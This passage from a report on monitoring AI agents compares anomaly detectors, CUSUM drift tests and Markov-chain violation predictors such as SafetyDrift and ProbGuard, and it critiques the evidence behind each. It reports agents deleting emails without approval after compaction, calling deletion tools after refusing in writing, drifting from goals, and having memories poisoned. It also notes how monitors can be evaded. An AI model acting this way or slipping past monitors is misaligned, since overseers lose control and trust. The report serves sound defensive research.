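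Liu and colleagues tested whether TrajAD could handle an unfamiliar subject by training a version without any embodied tasks and then testing it on those tasks. Its macro-F1 was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% when training included them, but its success at locating the fault fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. The similar macro-F1 is good evidence that TrajAD learned something general about the faults in TrajBench. But the researchers had made the faults in the embodied tasks in the same way as the rest, so the result doesn't show that it would recognise faults with a different origin.

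Detectors may do worse on real failures than on TrajBench. In TrajBench's faulty runs, a language model writes everything after the altered step, continuing a run it did not begin. The normal runs have no such switch, so a detector could score well by detecting the change in style rather than the error. Each faulty run also contains one planted error at a definite step. A real agent may misread a request slightly, make a reasonable choice based on that misreading, and end up far from the task with no step that is clearly the first mistake.

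Trajectory Guard's main test has a similar weakness. GPT-5 made the bad trajectories by adding steps to good ones, so they were usually longer than the originals. Since the detector reconstructs long sequences less accurately even when they are valid, length alone may explain some of its success.

The most realistic positive result comes from the company's own testers. Liu and colleagues applied TraceAegis to an agent the company uses to find software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a payload hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running a check that should have come first. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 attacks on the agent's sequence of actions. But the agent follows a fixed five-stage workflow, which makes a change of order easy to recognise. An agent that does whatever employees ask would be much harder to profile. The paper also doesn't report how many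 ordinary runs TraceAegis flagged.

### New tasks and harmful routines

A detector that learns from past runs can flag legitimate new work and accept a harmful habit, like the Friday emails to the contractor. TraceAegis could make both mistakes. If the hospital opened a sleep clinic, TraceAegis would flag the first correct referral there because its path would be new. If the triage tool was sending patients with chest pain to dermatology while TraceAegis was building its profile, that error would become a rule. An adversary who knows the baseline can also try to keep the agent's behaviour within it.

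The way TraceAegis writes its rules could make both mistakes more likely. It instructs the language model to keep conditions that appear in most examples and remove outliers. The rules therefore keep common errors and may leave out rare but correct referrals. New runs can also add relationships between tools to the profile, but they cannot remove old ones.

The same problem affected the detectors of the 1990s. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008), in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, reviewed a decade of this work and reported that many of the anomalies they had detected were not malicious, such as failed print jobs and badly configured systems. Normal behaviour also varied greatly between sites. Only 29% of the distinct system-call sequences that a printing program produced at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also appeared in its profile at the University of New Mexico.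 AI agents probably vary even more, since they lack the fixed code that kept the printing program fairly predictable.

Hofmeyr and colleagues intended some of these alarms. They distinguished normal behaviour from legal behaviour, which is anything the program's code allows. A program that runs out of disk space may follow a legal path through its code, but its owner would still want to know about the problem. An alarm about a new kind of task can also be useful if someone can check it quickly and the detector does not treat it as proof of harm.

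Comparing a run with its task makes a detector less likely to flag new kinds of work as abnormal, because an unfamiliar sequence of actions can still suit the request. Trajectory Guard and TrajAD both make this comparison, and TrajAD's results on embodied tasks suggest that it can work in domains the detector was not trained on. But it does not detect harmful requests. If an employee asks an agent to send confidential customer records to a contractor and the agent does so, the run matches the task. A different baseline, such as the agent's permissions, might catch the leak but would have its own weaknesses.

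One way to tolerate harmless novelty is to scale the response to the amount of unfamiliar behaviour. Forrest and colleagues describe pH, an extension to the Linux operating system that delayed unfamiliar system calls instead of blocking them. The delay for an isolated unfamiliar call was too short for the user to notice, but it grew exponentially when such calls clustered, and real attacks could stall for hours or days. This approach might also suit agents, because a few seconds' delay would barely disrupt a legitimate new task, while a run with many unfamiliar steps would slow down enough for a person to look at it.

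## Detecting slow change across many runs

A detector that evaluates one run at a time can miss a change that is small in every run. Suppose the software company's coding agent used to average 2.0 external calls (requests to services outside the company) per run and now averages 2.5. A run with three external calls is ordinary both before and after the rise, so the change is visible only in the records of many runs.

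### Why an agent's behaviour drifts

A change in the mix of tasks can produce this rise without any fault. Suppose small corrections need 1.8 external calls on average and software library upgrades need 2.8. If upgrades grow from 20% to 70% of the work, the overall average rises from 2.0 to 2.5, even though the agent handles each kind of task as it did before. A monitor can avoid this false alarm by comparing each run's call count with the count expected for that kind of task, but collecting enough runs of rare kinds may take months.

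A changed model or prompt usually causes a sudden jump, but the jump can look gradual if the company moves its agents to the new version a few at a time. The change is deliberate, so it isn't a fault in itself. Update records like those AEBA requires would show whether the drift began with the update.

Changes in memory are harder to judge, because many agents keep notes from earlier runs that are supposed to change what they do. These notes become a fault when they are wrong or when an attacker has planted them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document found in a routine web search could corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. Neither session would necessarily look abnormal. The survey also reports that MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries, planted false memories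 with a 98.2% success rate. It covers 116 papers up to April 2026, and none of the benchmarks in it tests attacks that build up across sessions.

An agent can also lose a safety instruction when the harness shortens a long conversation. This is always a fault, because nobody has withdrawn the instruction.

### The cumulative-sum test

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they are too large to put down to chance. After each run, the monitor adds the number of external calls to a running total, then subtracts the expected value and a small allowance. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero. If the total passes a limit, the monitor raises an alarm. For the coding agent, with xₜ external calls in run t, an allowance of 0.25 and a limit of 8, the rule is

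Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 2.0 − 0.25), with an alarm when Sₜ > 8.

The allowance makes the sum tend to fall while the agent behaves normally. A common choice is half the rise that the company wants to detect. Six runs might go like this:

| Run | External calls | Calls minus 2.25 | Sum after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
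| 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 1 | −1.25 | 1.75 |

The simpler alternative is to raise an alarm whenever a single run has more than 5.0 calls. If the counts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, this limit is three standard deviations above the old mean. An ordinary run exceeds it with probability 0.00135, or about once in 741 runs. After the mean rises to 2.5, the probability is 0.0062, so the alarm takes about 161 runs on average to go off.

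For the cumulative sum, a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of runs before an alarm:

N ≈ (e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²).

Here d is the true mean minus 2.25, and b is the limit plus 1.166, which corrects for the sum moving in jumps. With b = 9.166, the approximation gives 738 runs between false alarms when the mean is still 2.0 (d = −0.25), and 29 runs to an alarm when it is 2.5 (d = 0.25). The cumulative sum therefore detects this change more than five times as fast, with false alarms about as frequent.

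| True mean calls per run | Average runs to an alarm, single-run limit | Average runs to an alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (no change) | 741 | 738 |
| 2.2 | 391 | 117 |
| 2.5 | 161 | 29 |
| 3.0 | 44 | 11 |
| 5.0 | 2 | 3 |

The single-run limit is still useful for detecting large jumps. One run with nine external calls would immediately exceed it, but would only raise the sum from zero to 6.75. A company could use both tests, but it would get nearly twice as many false alarms.

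These figures assume that the runs are independent, that the company knows the true mean, that the standard deviation stays at 1, and that the sum is at zero when the change begins. Some of these assumptions will be false for real agents. Counts are whole numbers and can't be negative, so a normal distribution is only a rough fit. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, with the same mean of 2.0, about one ordinary run in 60 would have more than five calls.

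The company also has to estimate the mean. An estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of 0.1, and if the true mean were 2.1, the cumulative sum would give a false alarm about once every 264 runs. Runs may also not be independent, since one outage at an outside service can make dozens of runs repeat their calls.

The expected value should stay fixed while the test runs, so that a slow rise does not become part of the baseline.

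### The Agent Stability Index

A real agent may change in many ways at once, and a count of external calls captures only one of them. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes combining twelve measures into an Agent Stability Index (ASI) for systems of several cooperating agents. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable, and the index is

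ASI = 0.30R + 0.25T + 0.25C + 0.20B.

Each letter is the average of three measures. R covers the consistency of the agents' answers, reasoning and confidence. T covers which tools they call, in what order and with what parameters. C covers how often the agents agree, how efficiently they hand over work and whether they keep to their roles. B covers the length of the agents' answers, new kinds of error and how often a person has to step in. Rath calculates the index over a moving window of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

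Rath reports that drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions in 847 simulated workflows. Rath modelled how systems built on GPT-4 and Claude 3 models might behave rather than observing them, so the speed of the drift depends on what went into the simulation. The paper's observation windows of up to 18 months are also simulated time. The median counts drift as an index below 0.85, which is a looser threshold than the one for the proposed alarm.

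The evidence that drift causes harm is partly circular. Drifted systems needed human help 0.98 times per task, compared with 0.31 for stable ones. But the index used to measure drift includes how often people step in, so systems with a low score would tend to need more help whatever else had changed.

The index could also be a poor safety alarm because it averages so many measures. Each of the three tool measures has a weight of about 8%. If an agent's choice of tools became completely unstable and everything else stayed perfect, the index would fall only to 0.92. A separate cumulative sum for each important measure would be more likely to detect the change, though every extra test adds false alarms.

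### Safety instructions lost in compaction

Experiments on real models give much firmer evidence about one cause of drift, known as compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run approaches that limit, the harness usually replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. The summary may preserve the state of the task but leave out a rule about how to do it.

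Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then harmless work, and then a request that would break the rule. While the full conversation was in view, no model broke a rule in 189 episodes. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of episodes. Without a rule, the same models did the forbidden thing in 47% of episodes, so compaction removed much of the rule's effect.

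Summaries that dropped the rule explain most of this. Three language models judged whether each of 81 summaries kept the rule, and Chen took the majority verdict. None of the 18 episodes whose summary kept the rule ended in a violation, compared with 40% of the 63 whose summary dropped it. Violations also depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of a set of company-specific rules when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

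Rules specific to one company are the most vulnerable to compaction. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points after compaction, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse to break these norms even without a written rule. A company that tested its agent only on obviously dangerous requests could therefore miss the problem.

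Chen deliberately used short summaries, so the 30% figure may be too high for harnesses that allow longer ones. As the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a test based on a reported incident. An agent was asked to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was in its context.

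Long runs may go through compaction several times. In common schemes, each new summary also condenses the old ones (*CliffCompaction*, 2026), so a rule has to survive every round. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) tested this on 20 real sets of agent instructions, using the compaction prompt from Anthropic's Claude Code. Of the safety rules, 53% survived one round and 10% survived five. The test was severe, because each round halved the text, leaving about 3% of it after five rounds.

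Across many runs, this fault would look like drift. If the company's tasks gradually became longer, more runs would reach compaction and more would break rules, even though the model and its instructions had stayed the same. Recording how often each run went through compaction would let a monitor compare long runs with short ones.

Before such a trend appears, the harness can keep a separate list of the rules in force, check after every compaction that each one is still in the context, and restore any that are missing. When Chen restored the rules after each compaction, using about 47 tokens, violations in the main test fell to zero. This works only if the rules have already been identified. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to collect them from the user's messages, and it retained over 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for the ordinary compaction methods they tested.

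### Drift inherited from another agent

Recent models can hold on to a goal under pressure and still pick up bad habits from an earlier agent. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a simulated hedge fund in which the agent had to maximise profit while messages urged it to favour low emissions instead. They scored drift from 0 to 1 as

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total money.

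An agent with 80% of its money in profitable stocks and 20% in stocks that served the other goal would score 0.2. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while all the newer models scored at or near zero.

Menon and colleagues then let the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version, the goal changed after a long first phase, and only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten steps.

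When a company replaces a model but keeps its conversations or notes, the new model might continue the old one's mistakes. Tests that start with an empty history could miss this. A fairer test would start the new model from real histories, including some that had gone wrong.

The experiment is a limited measure of drift in deployed agents. The first takeover test used a single GPT-4o-mini run, which each model continued ten times, and stronger models have since appeared. Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt explicitly told it to use its whole budget, including money already invested. In the version where the goal changed, several models bought the right new stocks but failed to sell the old ones, which is closer to an incomplete correction than to a new goal.

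### Refusing in text and then acting

In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked seven older models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six refused in writing, but four of them (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5) then called tools. In one run, the model called the request unethical and illegal, read the patient file several times, and then tried to run code that would remove the record.

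This was a pilot with one run per model on that request and at most ten turns per run, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. The scoring was also strict, since any tool call counted as a failure, even if the model only read the file. A refusal did not end the run, so a model that refused had further chances to act.

Yu and colleagues propose a check that compares what the agent has said with the tool call it is about to make. On the recorded runs, it flagged every failure before the first action that would have changed anything. But the check reused the logic that had scored those runs, so this is weak evidence that it would work on new ones. After a refusal, a harness could more simply end the run or ask a person. It could also count the runs in which a tool call follows a refusal and apply a cumulative sum to that count, which would show whether the behaviour was becoming more common.

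### The missing long-term record

None of this work followed a production agent through months of ordinary use. The experiments show that particular causes can change an agent's behaviour within one session or one simulated task, but they don't show how often or how quickly deployed agents drift. Companies that run many agents may well have the logs needed to measure this.

*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) comes somewhat closer, with 58 everyday work conversations between one of the researchers and AI assistants. The researchers measure how much each message helps to predict the next one, beyond what the message before it already reveals. A fall over time could mean that instructions or tool results were no longer reaching the model. Replacing messages with others from the same conversation lowered the measure by about 90%, so it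 does respond to a broken link. But the data contain no known case of drift, and the researchers did not test an alarm threshold, a false-alarm rate or a detection delay.

A company could start collecting this evidence by giving its agent the same tasks every week, with its current memory and prompt. Giving those tasks to a second copy with an empty memory would help show whether the agent's memory caused a change. Some tasks would need to be long enough to trigger compaction.

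## Predicting a violation with a Markov model

Detectors respond to behaviour that has already happened. To stop an email before it is sent, a company needs to estimate what its agent will do next, and a Markov chain is one of the simplest ways to do this. It models a run as a series of moves between a fixed set of states, where the probability of each move depends only on the current state. The company assigns a state to each step of the agent's past runs and counts how often one state follows another. From these counts, it calculates how likely each state is to lead to a violation within the next few steps. During a live run, the monitor looks up the probability for the current state and raises an alarm if it is above a limit.

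### Counting moves between states

The agent that summarises customer feedback and can send email rarely repeats a trajectory exactly, so counting whole trajectories would not help predict a violation. At each moment of a run, the company could instead record only whether the agent has read a confidential customer file yet. The agent is "clean" before it reads one and "exposed" afterwards. Each run ends either in a violation, when customer data leaves the company, or in a safe finish.

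Suppose the records of 200 runs contain these moves:

| Current state | To clean | To exposed | To violation | To safe finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 300 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Exposed | 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 200 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition probabilities. An exposed agent stays exposed with probability 0.5, commits a violation with probability 0.2 and finishes safely with probability 0.3. The two end states are absorbing, which means that a run that enters one never leaves it. The clean and exposed states are transient.

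With the transient states listed first, the transition matrix P has four blocks:

| | To transient states | To absorbing states |
|---|---|---|
| From transient states | Q | R |
| From absorbing states | 0 | I |

I is the identity matrix, so a finished run stays in its final state. In the example, Q has the rows (0.6, 0.2) and (0, 0.5). The column of R for violations, written r, is (0, 0.2).

### Calculating the risk

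An exposed agent can commit a violation at the next step, with probability 0.2. It can also stay exposed for one step and then commit one (0.5 × 0.2), or stay exposed for two steps first (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2). Its risk within three steps is therefore 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. The same sum works for any number of states:

risk within h steps from state i = [(I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(h−1)) r]ᵢ

The risk that an agent in state i commits a violation within h steps is the entry of P^h in row i and the violation column. For a clean agent, the risk within three steps is only 0.084, because the agent has to read a confidential file before it can commit a violation.

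As h grows, the sum of the powers of Q approaches the fundamental matrix, N = (I − Q)^−1. Each entry of N is the average number of steps that a run starting in one state spends in another. Here N has the rows (2.5, 1) and (0, 2), so a run that starts clean spends an average of 2.5 steps clean and one step exposed. Multiplying N by r gives the probability that the run ever ends in a violation, which is 0.2 from clean and 0.4 from exposed. The probability of 0.2 from clean matches the records, where 40 of the 200 runs ended in a violation.

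If the company chooses a horizon of three steps and a limit of 0.3, the monitor will raise an alarm as soon as the agent reads a confidential file. The company can calculate all the probabilities in advance, so the live check is very fast. But every exposed run gets the same estimate of 0.35, whatever else the agent is doing.

### Leaving out the safe finish

A chain built only from moves between steps has no state for a safe finish. Its counts would exclude the 60 exposed runs that finished safely, leaving 100 moves that stayed exposed and 40 violations. The probability of staying exposed would rise to 100/140, or 0.71, and the probability of a violation to 0.29.

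| Horizon | Risk from exposed, with a safe finish | Risk from exposed, without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 3 steps | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 5 steps | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 10 steps | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| No limit | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Both columns describe the same agent, but the right-hand column gives the probability of a violation assuming the run is certain to continue until one happens or the horizon is reached. With a limit of 0.5 and a horizon of three steps, the chain without a safe finish would flag every exposed run, and the other chain would flag none.

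### SafetyDrift

Dhodapkar and Pishori's SafetyDrift uses a chain of this second kind. It records three facts about a run: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations of these facts into five levels called safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. In the email example, reading the confidential file puts the run at mild. Writing the summary leaves it there, and emailing the summary outside the company moves it straight to violated.

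The researchers ran an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office tasks, five to ten times each, which gave 357 traces. They used 285 of these to estimate the transition probabilities:

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
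| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

This matrix gives a run in a mild state a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, but a run in a critical state only a 29.5% chance. This unexpected order arises because the matrix mixes different kinds of task. Mild states were especially common in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while critical states occurred in all kinds of task.

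Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate transition matrix for each of four task categories. In research and communication tasks, the five-step risk was 85.1% from the mild state and 96.9% from the elevated state. In data-handling tasks, it was between 56% and 67% from every state. In system administration and code debugging, it was always below 5%.

The monitor's test results given earlier (94.7% detection, 11.8% false alarms and 3.7 steps of lead time) come from only 72 traces, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (83% to 99% for detection and 5% to 27% for false alarms). The monitor also had an advantage over the language models it was compared with, because it followed each run using the same rules that the researchers had used to label the violations.

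The reported speed of under 0.001 milliseconds per step seems to exclude the time a language model takes to classify the 15% of steps that the rules can't. If each call to the model took 588 milliseconds, as the paper's simplest language-model judge did, the average would be about 88 milliseconds per step.

### Does every agent eventually violate?

Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised, because the probability of reaching the violated state is 1 from every other state. They attribute this to the design of the states, in which the record of data access and tool use can never go down. But the result also depends on the chain having no safe end state. If a run can always reach a violation and can't end anywhere else, the probability of reaching one is 1, however small the risk at each step. In the experiment, 171 of the 357 runs finished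 without a violation.

The paper accepts that real agents complete their tasks and stop, and says that the risk within a limited number of steps is what matters in practice. However, leaving safe finishes out of the model inflates that risk too, as the toy chain shows. The effect should be largest where many runs finish safely, and absent in research and communication tasks, because none of those runs finished safely.

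*TraceToChain*, a method from *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), avoids the problem by giving the chain both a success state and a failure state. When a run finishes, the method counts a move from the run's last state to the matching end state. If a time limit cuts the run off, the method counts only the moves up to that point. On controlled traces from seven agent frameworks, the fitted chains predicted the share of runs that would succeed within a given number of steps to within 0.053. The paper leaves tests on real benchmark runs to future work. The chain's failure state also represents failure at the task, not a violation. An agent can do exactly what an employee asked and still commit a violation, for example by emailing customer details outside the company.

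### A simpler rule with the same score

SafetyDrift's monitor is told the category of each task, and the category alone is a very good predictor of violations in this experiment.

| Category | Runs | Violations | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |

Based on the counts in this table, a rule that flags every research, communication and data-handling run, whatever the agent does, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). SafetyDrift caught 94.7% of violations and flagged 11.8% of safe runs.

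The match may be even closer on the test set, which had 38 violations and 34 safe runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept about a fifth of the traces from each category for testing. An exact fifth of the two risky categories would contain 36 violations and 4 safe runs. The simple rule would then catch 36 of the 38 violations and wrongly flag 4 of the 34 safe runs, the same as the monitor.

The five-step risks suggest why. If the limit were 0.5, every data-handling run would be above it from the start, and no system administration or debugging run would ever reach it. The chain would then add almost no information beyond the run's category. The paper doesn't report results for each category, so the monitor could also have made different mistakes that happen to add up to the same totals.

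The paper doesn't test this rule. It compares SafetyDrift with no monitor, a keyword filter and two language-model judges, none of which uses a risk estimate for the category. The simple rule would give more warning because it can raise an alarm before the first step. But flagging every task that involves customer correspondence would be of little use to a company that wants its agent to do those tasks. A better test of the chain would be whether it can distinguish the 80 data-handling runs that ended in a violation from the 20 that didn't.

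### ProbGuard: choosing the states

ProbGuard (called Pro2Guard in earlier versions of the paper) derives its states from the safety requirement. An expert first defines what is unsafe. For the household robot, this is when the stove is on, the robot is outside the kitchen and ten minutes have passed. ProbGuard turns this definition into three yes-or-no questions, and the answers at any moment form the state. With n questions there are up to 2ⁿ states, though some combinations of answers may be impossible.

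The system then counts moves between states, as in the toy chain. In one example from Wang and Wei, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 of those times, which gives a probability of 16.85%.

Plain counting gives a probability of zero to any move that never appears in the records. This is dangerous if the missing move leads to a violation, because the chain may then predict no risk at all. ProbGuard uses Laplace smoothing, which adds 1 to the count of every possible move:

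estimated probability = (times the move occurred + 1) / (visits to the state + number of possible moves)

If a state has three possible next states and the robot has visited it 30 times without an accident, the estimated probability of an accident at the next step is 1/33, or about 3%. The expert also has to list the impossible moves, such as a crashed car reaching its destination, so that they keep a probability of zero.

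ProbGuard calculates the risk with PRISM, a model checker that takes a Markov chain and a precisely written requirement and calculates the probability that a run will meet the requirement. The usual requirement is AG ¬unsafe, which means that no possible future reaches an unsafe state. ProbGuard acts when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. For example, if the probability is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, ProbGuard can stop the robot or add a warning to its prompt that names the rule and the predicted danger.

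The three questions about the stove don't distinguish a robot that left the kitchen one minute ago from one that left nine minutes ago, so both get the same estimated risk. Wang and Wei solve this for traffic rules with deadlines by adding a countdown to the state. If a car must move off within ten seconds of a green light, the countdown starts at 100 control cycles of a tenth of a second each. The estimated risk can then rise as time runs out, but the chain needs many more states.

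Running PRISM takes an average of 430 milliseconds per decision. Storing the results for every state in advance reduces the delay to less than 50 milliseconds for a chain with 32 states.

### Early warnings and false alarms in driving

Wang and Wei first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. The test is evidence about the prediction method, but not about AI agents as this report uses the term. They learned a Markov chain from 30 traces for each of seven scenarios that led to a violation in a simulator. They measured false alarms on safe drives in six other kinds of scenario.

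| Scenario | Warning at θ = 0.3 | Warning at θ = 0.5 | Warning at θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Red light, first case | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| Collision, first case | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| Red light, second case | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Red light, third case | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| Collision, second case | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
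| Traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| **False-alarm rate on safe drives** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

ProbGuard warned of every violation, up to 15.84 seconds ahead without any false alarms. But at the same threshold, it gave less than a second of warning in three of the seven scenarios. The shortest warning, 0.01 seconds, would arrive too late because ProbGuard takes roughly 0.1 seconds to make a prediction in this system.

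The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold where ProbGuard also flagged every safe drive, so this figure is little evidence of its ability to predict. It may mostly reflect how long the simulation ran before the collision. Wang and Wei recommend a threshold of 0.3 for this reason.

### Safety and completed tasks in the household

The other test used an agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, that controlled a simulated household robot. ProbGuard again learned from 30 traces per task. When the probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, it either stopped the robot or added a warning to the prompt and let the robot continue.

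| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Unsafe runs avoided | Completed runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show how much each rate fell as a share of its level without a monitor.

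Stopping the robot at the strictest threshold nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but it also prevented most of the useful work. About 87% of runs ended neither unsafe nor completed, presumably because ProbGuard had stopped them. A program that stopped runs at random would reduce unsafe and completed runs by the same proportion. ProbGuard did better than random stopping at every threshold, by 11 to 21 percentage points, so its predictions contain some information, but they are still far from separating safe runs from unsafe ones.

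Warning the robot worked much better than stopping it. Warnings cut the unsafe rate by about two thirds, while the completion rate fell only from 59.38% to 47.74%. A false alarm does less harm when the robot can read the warning and carry on. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the completion rate with warnings as 80.4%, but that figure is 47.74% as a share of the original 59.38%.

It's less clear how much of this improvement came from the predictions. If the strictest threshold stopped about 87% of runs, it would also have produced a warning in most runs. A fixed safety reminder in every prompt might have worked nearly as well, but Wang and Wei don't report testing this.

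### How many runs the chain needs

ProbGuard has a mathematical guarantee on the size of its errors, called a probably approximately correct (PAC) bound. The estimated probability is within ε of the true one ("approximately") with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of recorded runs ("probably"). Wang and Wei use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so if the true probability of staying safe is 0.7, the estimate should be between 0.6 and 0.8 at least 95% of the time.

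The guarantee comes from Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*. Their simpler result covers one probability, that a run from the starting state will reach a failure before it returns to the start. They prove that a chain learned by plain counting gives exactly the same estimate as the share of recorded runs that failed. The chain therefore needs no more runs than any other estimate of a proportion:

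n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) [1/4 − (|1/2 − p| − 2ε/3)²]

Here n is the number of runs and p is the share that failed. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula never requires more than 185 runs. With only 30 runs and the same δ, it guarantees an error of no more than about 0.25 in the worst case. If the predicted chance of staying safe is 50%, the true chance could then be anywhere from 25% to 75%. That range includes several of the thresholds in the household test, so the guarantee is too loose to determine whether the monitor should act.

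For driving, Wang and Wei say the guarantee requires 185 to 1,016 traces. They acknowledge that their 30 traces are too few, and explain that they wanted to test whether the monitor would be useful with a realistic amount of data. The experiments can show that it was useful on those tasks, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the chains they used.

This result also covers only the risk from the starting state, while a monitor has to estimate the risk from whatever state the run has reached. If only six of the 30 recorded runs reached that state, the estimate depends on those six runs.

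A stronger result from Bazille and colleagues covers every state and every requirement that can be written in CTL, the logic ProbGuard uses. The result requires a minimum number of visits to each state. This minimum grows with the square of a number that measures how much small errors in the transition probabilities can distort the final estimate.

When a system rarely changes state, small errors in a Markov model's estimated transition probabilities can cause large errors in its predictions. A car that has a 0.001 chance of crashing in each control cycle, and the same chance of arriving safely, will crash on half of its journeys. If the estimates are 0.0005 for crashing and 0.0015 for arriving, each is off by only 0.0005, but the predicted share of journeys that end in a crash falls from 50% to 25%.

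In the household tests, the distortion number ranged from 1 to 481, and the stronger guarantee would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 traces. In the driving tests, the distortion number was between 10 million and 100 million, because the car stayed in the same state more than 99.9% of the time. Wang and Wei therefore gave up smoothing and the stronger guarantee for driving. Plain counting needs far fewer traces, but it again misses dangerous moves that never appear in the records.

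### When the states leave out something important

Collecting more traces will not fix a badly chosen set of states. Suppose that half of the runs in the exposed state come from tasks that end in an outside email, and 90% of those runs end in a violation. The other half come from tasks that end in an internal report, and 10% of those runs end in a violation. A chain with a single exposed state will estimate the risk at 50% for every run. That is the correct average, but it is 40 percentage points too low for the email tasks and 40 points too high for the report tasks.

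The PAC bound doesn't cover this error because its proof assumes that the real system is a Markov chain whose states are already known. Under the Markov assumption, the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. Wang and Wei state that their guarantee doesn't cover poor abstraction, which they name as one of the main threats to their results.

SafetyDrift's states can omit facts needed to tell whether a violation has occurred. Suppose an agent emails a colleague a harmless question, then reads a confidential file, and then permanently deletes a temporary copy. The state records that the agent has accessed sensitive data, has used the network at some point and has just done something irreversible. As written, the rules classify this combination as a violation, although no confidential data has left the company. The state doesn't record what the email contained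 or that the agent sent it before reading the file.

A builder can test the Markov assumption by checking whether earlier states help predict the next one. Dhodapkar and Pishori found that SafetyDrift's chain predicted the next state correctly 75.3% of the time from the current state alone, 81.6% with one earlier state and 83.6% with two. A statistical test rejected the assumption. They kept the simpler chain because a monitor that also used the previous state had the same detection and false-alarm rates. This result is somewhat reassuring, but we would also expect it if the alarms depended mainly on the task's category.

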